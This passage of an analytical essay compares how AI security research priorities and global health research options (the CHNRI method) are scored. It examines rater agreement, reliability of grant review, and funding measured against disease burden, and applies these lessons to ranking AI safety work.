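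The deterrence strategy ranked first on importance. Its published mean and standard deviations fit only one set of ratings, from nine people: 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. These average 4.0 on the original scale. The frameworks for AI agents averaged 4.25 from twelve people but ranked third after the conversion. If one person had given the deterrence strategy a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have dropped by 10 points and it would have ranked seventh. A rough 95 percent interval for its score runs from 8 to 86, which includes the scores of all 19 other projects.

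Gekker and colleagues report that the standard deviations on the original scale ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 across all 68 projects and averaged 0.89. Because the conversion makes ordinary disagreement look huge, their main ranking tables show disagreement as shades of pink instead of numbers. Their appendix gives both sets of figures, so readers can see how little separates the top projects. Researchers in global health have studied disagreement among reviewers in more detail.

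The survey and the agenda do agree about some security work. O'Brien's respondents gave protected hardware 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, and the agenda likewise rates it important but very costly to advance. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave feedback on the survey and co-wrote the agenda, so the two sources weren't completely independent, but the scores came from separate exercises with different questions.

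The agenda adds most on auditing, one of the accountability topics that O'Brien and colleagues had to exclude. Auditing ranked eighth in the agenda for importance and second for cost-effectiveness. Readers could miss the cost-effectiveness ranking because the published list of the ten most cost-effective priorities leaves auditing out, though a note in the appendix mentions the omission. Researchers at Irregular, which sells audits and security tests, helped design the scoring. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. A funder who wanted more confidence in these rankings could ask people with no financial interest in auditing to rate it again.

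## Scoring research options in global health

Global health researchers have scored research topics for much longer than AI researchers have, and have tested how much the results depend on who does the scoring. Their most widely used method is named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) counts more than 200 published exercises. Igor Rudan, of the University of Edinburgh, led the method's development, so the paper is an insider's history.

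A CHNRI exercise ranks research options, which are questions somebody could study, such as whether a simpler resuscitation program would save newborns. Unlike Critch's table, a CHNRI list can include a question nobody has studied. The standard method doesn't score neglectedness, which health researchers usually measure separately by comparing spending with the harm a disease does.

### From questions to scores

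The organizers first set the context: the place, the population, the health problem, the deadline for results and the level of risk that funders would accept. Next they ask dozens of experts to propose options, and merge the duplicates. The experts then score every option, usually on five criteria:

- Answerability: could a study answer the question ethically?
- Effectiveness: could the answer lead to a treatment or program that works?
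- Deliverability: could health services provide it, and would people accept it?
- Burden reduction: could it improve health substantially?
- Equity: could it reach the most vulnerable people?

In *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia* (2011), an exercise by the World Health Organization (WHO), experts could answer yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), or leave a blank if they didn't know enough. For one question about answerability, they had to consider how much research capacity existed and how far current knowledge was from the goal. An option with few researchers and a large distance between current knowledge and the goal should therefore score lower. Critch treated the same distance as neglect and gave it a higher score. Rudan mentions an early exercise on primary health care that added a sixth criterion, the likelihood of filling a critical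 gap in knowledge, but most exercises have no similar criterion.

Suppose three raters consider whether parents could use a cheap skin thermometer to notice that a newborn is getting dangerously cold:

| Criterion | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Effectiveness | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 83% | 2 of 3 |
| Deliverability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 2 of 3 |
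| Burden reduction | 0.5 | 0 | blank | 25% | 1 of 3 |
| Equity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 1 of 3 |
| Mean | | | | 65% | 60% |

The score for each criterion is the mean of the answers, excluding blanks. Average expert agreement is the share of raters who gave the most common answer, averaged over the criteria. Funders, patients or the public can give the criteria different weights. If they counted burden reduction twice, the total score would fall from 65 to 58 percent.

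The agreement figure shows whether a middling score comes from raters who disagree or from raters who are all undecided. Three undecided raters would also have produced 50 percent for equity, but with full agreement. However, the figure reflects only the most common answer. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* (2024) replaces it with a measure based on entropy, which reflects how widely all the answers are spread. If half the raters say yes and half say no, both versions give 50 percent. If half say yes and the rest divide evenly between no and undecided, the old version still gives 50 percent and the new one gives 35 percent. Both versions ignore that undecided is closer to yes than no is.

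### Priorities for newborn health

*Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths* (Yoshida, Martines and colleagues, 2016) describes an exercise that WHO ran with a program of the charity Save the Children. It covered research that could improve newborns' survival and health by 2025. The organizers invited 200 of the most productive researchers in the field and 400 experts in health programs. Of those invited, 132 proposed 396 questions. The organizers reduced these to 205, which 91 people scored.

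| Rank | Research option | Score (confidence interval) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simplified resuscitation by trained health workers | 90 (85–91) | 77% |
| 2 | Spreading the skills to prevent and manage oxygen shortage at birth | 88 (83–89) | 74% |
| 3 | Simple rules that help community health workers spot infections | 86 (83–89) | 72% |
| 4 | Promoting exclusive breastfeeding where resources are scarce | 85 (79–89) | 72% |
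| 5 | Training community health workers in basic resuscitation | 83 (78–86) | 67% |
| 10 | Better care during labor and birth | 79 (71–82) | 65% |
| 55 | A stable, easily given form of a drug that helps preterm babies breathe | 71 (62–73) | 49% |
| 129 | Preventing preterm birth with nutritional supplements | 58 (48–63) | 42% |

Nine of the top ten options were about delivering treatments that already exist. The highest-scoring option for discovering a new treatment ranked 55th. Across the whole list, scores ranged from 47 to 90 percent and agreement from 34 to 77 percent. The intervals for the top three options lie entirely above the interval for the tenth, a much clearer separation than in the AI security agenda.

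Low agreement can reflect blank answers as well as disagreement. If 77 percent of scorers had said yes to the top option and the rest had been undecided, it would have scored 88.5. It scored 90, so some scorers must have left blanks, which lower the agreement figure but not the score. Agreement was lowest for discovery research, perhaps partly because many scorers felt unqualified to judge it.

Yoshida and colleagues point out that preventing preterm birth ranked low even though it might do more good than anything else on the list. They attribute this to doubts about whether research could answer the question. But typical scores suggest a broader explanation, since the ten leading discovery research options trailed the ten leading delivery research options by 30 points on equity and 22 on burden reduction, but only 16 on answerability.

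The deadline probably mattered too. Rudan's review of the first 50 exercises found that a horizon of 20 or 30 years favored discovery more than the usual ten years did. The newborn health exercise began only 12 years before its 2025 deadline, which left too little time for most new drugs to make a difference.

Only about one in six of the people invited did any scoring. Yoshida and colleagues warn that the top options may be the ones researchers know best, including work already under way. This bias would favor crowded topics and make the exercise's influence harder to judge. According to Rudan, a WHO team later looked for studies that addressed the top 20 priorities and found high uptake for eight, moderate uptake for eleven and low uptake for one. This is the most encouraging evidence of influence, but researchers might have done much of that work without the list, and the team had no comparison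 group of options that narrowly missed the top 20.

### Would other experts choose the same priorities?

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, used the 91 sets of scores to simulate panels of different sizes. For each size they drew 1,000 random panels, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and compared each panel's top 20 options with the full group's. A typical panel of 15 experts matched 12 of the 20, a panel of 55 matched 15, and a panel of 90 matched 16. Panels that answered at random would have matched about two. With 45 experts, the ranking of all 205 options had a correlation of 0.95 with the full group's ranking.

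They conclude that 45 to 55 experts are enough for a fairly stable result. Many exercises have had fewer. The five that WHO began in 2009, on the main causes of child deaths, had between 13 and 45 scorers each, and the first exercise, in South Africa, had six.

Even with 90 experts, chance partly determines which options make the list. Two separate panels of 90 would each have their own sampling error, so they would differ about as much as a panel of 45 differs from the full group. They would share roughly 14 of their top 20 options, so a funder with money for 20 projects would choose about six different ones depending on which panel she asked.

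Rudan writes that once 45 to 55 people have scored the options, adding even hundreds more cannot significantly change the ranking. This can be true only if the new scorers resemble the existing ones. In the newborn exercise, the 53 experts in rich countries and the 38 in poorer ones shared only 8 of their top 20 options, while researchers and non-researchers shared 10. Experts in poorer countries were more optimistic on every criterion. Their median score for burden reduction was 54 percent, compared with 32 percent among experts in rich countries. Some of the difference is due to the small size of the groups, but Yoshida and colleagues think location had a considerable effect, which a larger panel from the same countries would not have removed.

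A stable ranking can also be wrong, and nobody has a correct ranking to check it against. The developers' best evidence of accuracy is indirect. They asked about 200 people with a shared specialty factual questions with numerical answers. The group's average was close to the truth on questions within the specialty, less accurate on general knowledge, and entirely inaccurate on another specialty. Knowing facts about newborn care should help people judge which research is promising, but the experiment didn't test that.

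Some recent exercises compare the experts' list with one from a language model. The pandemic exercise presents ChatGPT's answers as strengthening its main conclusions. This is weak support, since the model was trained on published work that probably includes the experts' own, and it may repeat mistakes shared across the field.

Funders may have different priorities too. In 2009, WHO asked 16 representatives of funding agencies to rank the top ten research options for each of five causes of child death, from 1 to 10, by how likely their agencies were to fund them. The average ranks ran from 3.7 to 7.2. Random ranking would have produced averages from about 3.9 to 7.1, so the funders seem to have agreed very little about the order. Rudan reports that their views also often differed from researchers' views. The funders saw only the researchers' top 5 percent of options, so the two groups' views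 on weaker options can't be compared.

### When reviewers score the same grant applications

Grant review is a stricter test of whether experts agree, since reviewers read a detailed plan instead of a one-line question. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, typically asks about three scientists to review each application. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. The outcome appeared to depend more on which reviewer was assigned to an application than on the research it proposed.

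*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports part of the team's explanation, which is that each reviewer was consistent but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for people to score by their own scales, but experts in poorer countries still said yes more often.

Discussion improves agreement less than it appears to. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After panels discussed the applications, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. CHNRI scorers normally work alone, so discussion cannot make their agreement look stronger than it is. The AI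 risk experts who read one another's reasons before revising their estimates may have reached a consensus that other experts would not share, and only a second, separate group could show whether they had.

Other studies measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between applications. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

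k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) analyzed an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications, with about 26 reviews per application. For overall impact, the combined reliability of three reviewers was 0.2, and reaching 0.5 required 12 reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) started from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found higher reliability, though still below the 0.75 that researchers often call good.

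The same formula gives a rough estimate for the newborn exercise. A correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking corresponds to a reliability of about 0.90 for 45 scorers, which implies about 0.17 for one:

| Scores | One rater | Typical group | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US applications (Forscher and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.2 with 3 raters | 36 |
| Norwegian applications (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 with 3 to 5 | 8–14 |
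| Newborn research options (estimate) | 0.17 | 0.95 with 91 | 15 |

So a CHNRI scorer is probably no more reliable than a grant reviewer. The ranking is more stable because 91 people contributed to it.

Forscher and colleagues also found large differences between criteria. Ratings of an application's significance, which is close to what other scorers call importance, needed 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, perhaps because they could count past grants and papers. Forscher and colleagues note that such counts can be reliable without validly measuring merit. Input-based neglectedness scores can also be reliable without being valid, and may be a poor guide to where the next researcher would do most good.

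Better reviewers may not reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable habits such as harshness accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement, and correcting everyone's scores for leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5 percent. Reviews by specialists showed 15 percent more disagreement than other reviews, possibly because specialists notice more to argue about or receive the hardest applications. Disagreement was about 6 percent lower among reviewers with more responsibility for an application. A review of controlled trials on training reviewers found only ten trials and no clear evidence that any method works.

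Reliability is sometimes low because the applications are similar in quality. NIH eventually funded all 48 applications in the experiment that Forscher and colleagues analyzed, and reviewers can't be expected to agree on how to rank applications that are about equally good. Of the four funders, a Norwegian foundation had the least disagreement but also the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015) reports very high agreement about applications for European research grants, and suggests that the applications' generally high quality may be part of the reason.

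CHNRI's agreement figure cannot be used as a measure of reliability. If every expert answered yes to every question about every option, agreement would be 100 percent, but all the options would have the same score. The figure also tends to rise with the score, because an option can score 90 percent only if most of the answers are yes. To check whether a ranking would hold with different raters, readers need the individual answers so they can repeat the resampling.

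### Research spending and disease burden

Researchers usually identify neglected diseases by comparing research spending on each disease with its burden. They measure burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with disability, adjusted for its severity. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) compared NIH funding for 29 conditions in 2006 with their burden in the United States. Burden explained 33 percent of the variation in funding, down from 39 percent in a similar analysis for 1996, even though an official review had recommended in between that NIH pay more attention to burden.

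Spending on particular diseases changed a great deal over the next decade. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* compares 46 conditions in 2008 and 2019, in inflation-adjusted dollars. The last column below converts the amounts to 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, as if NIH were the only funder:

| Condition | 2008 ($ million) | 2019 ($ million) | Change | Neglectedness score |
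|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 530 | 2,398 | +352% | 4.6 to 3.2 |
| Tuberculosis | 183 | 488 | +167% | 5.5 to 4.6 |
| Malaria | 170 | 196 | +15% | 5.5 to 5.4 |
| HIV/AIDS | 3,770 | 3,037 | −19% | 2.8 to 3.0 |
| Interpersonal violence | 236 | 141 | −40% | 5.3 to 5.7 |

Two of these conditions became more neglected by this measure, so it would be wrong to assume that neglect always declines with time. HIV received about 21 times as much funding as tuberculosis in 2008 and about six times as much in 2019. Whether that change brought funding closer to need depends on whether need is measured by American or global disease burden. Malaria causes little illness in the United States, so research on it can look generously funded relative to American burden even when it looks badly neglected relative to global burden.

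Funding for health programs has similar gaps. Yoshida and colleagues report that only 10 percent of donor aid for reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health mentioned newborns at all, though newborns made up 44 percent of the children who died before age five in 2011. The word "stillbirth" appeared twice in the main international aid database between 2002 and 2010, when millions of stillbirths occurred every year. These figures reflect donors' attention as well as their money, since a project can help newborns without using the word.

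The main objection to ranking research by burden is that burden does not measure what research could achieve. Suppose condition A causes the loss of 4 million years of healthy life annually, condition B causes the loss of 1 million, and research on each receives $40 million. Relative to its burden, A is four times as neglected. But suppose another $10 million would have a 2 percent chance of halving A's burden or a 20 percent chance of halving B's. The expected gain would be 40,000 years of healthy life annually if the money were spent on A and 100,000 if it were spent on B.

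A large burden can also persist because people don't receive treatments that already work. The scorers in the newborn exercise apparently thought this was often the case, since they preferred research on delivering treatments. A small burden may result from past spending and could grow again if that spending stopped.

CHNRI addresses the objection by making burden reduction one criterion among several, and some exercises leave it out. *A WHO global research priority agenda for wasting and nutritional oedema* (2026), on severe undernutrition in young children, kept only answerability, effectiveness, deliverability and equity. But a CHNRI score estimates how promising research is, not how much money already goes to it. A funder who wants to estimate the value of the next dollar therefore needs both the score and the spending figures.

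### Applying the method to AI research

The fixed questions would be the easiest part for AI scorers to adopt. The WHO exercise on undernutrition asked whether research was feasible, ethical and possible to finish by 2030. A similar question for neglect might be whether the people now working on an area could complete the necessary research by 2035 without new funding. Raters would still disagree, but they would all assume the same deadline and supply of researchers, neither of which Critch's scores specify.

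More raters would also help. The 2025 survey of AI specialists had about five per sub-area, and if they were as reliable as the newborn scorers, their combined reliability would be about 0.5. CHNRI gets more raters by letting every expert score the whole list and leave answers blank. This would work less well for an area like agent foundations, which has very few specialists. The 45th person to score it would probably come from another field, and the CHNRI developers' experiment found that groups do badly outside their specialty.

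Publishing every rater's answers would take almost no effort. The resampling study was possible because anyone could download the newborn scores. With comparable data, 80,000 Hours could have estimated how large a gap between two problems' scores had to be to be meaningful, instead of relying on a rule of thumb.

AI researchers have no equivalent of the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). Health funders can use DALYs to compare tuberculosis with dementia because statisticians count deaths and disability from both. Most of the harm that existential safety research aims to prevent has not happened, so estimates of its size depend on forecasts and on how much weight a scorer gives to future generations. Adding raters can make the average forecast more stable, but it cannot replace measurement or settle which harms ought to count.

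Scores for research meant to prevent a catastrophe several decades away will also take much longer to check, and the people who assigned them may never find out whether they were right. In global health, a trial can show within a few years whether resuscitation training saves newborns, and countries can watch their death rates in the meantime. Even so, after nearly two decades of CHNRI exercises, Rudan says researchers still need to establish what difference the rankings made.
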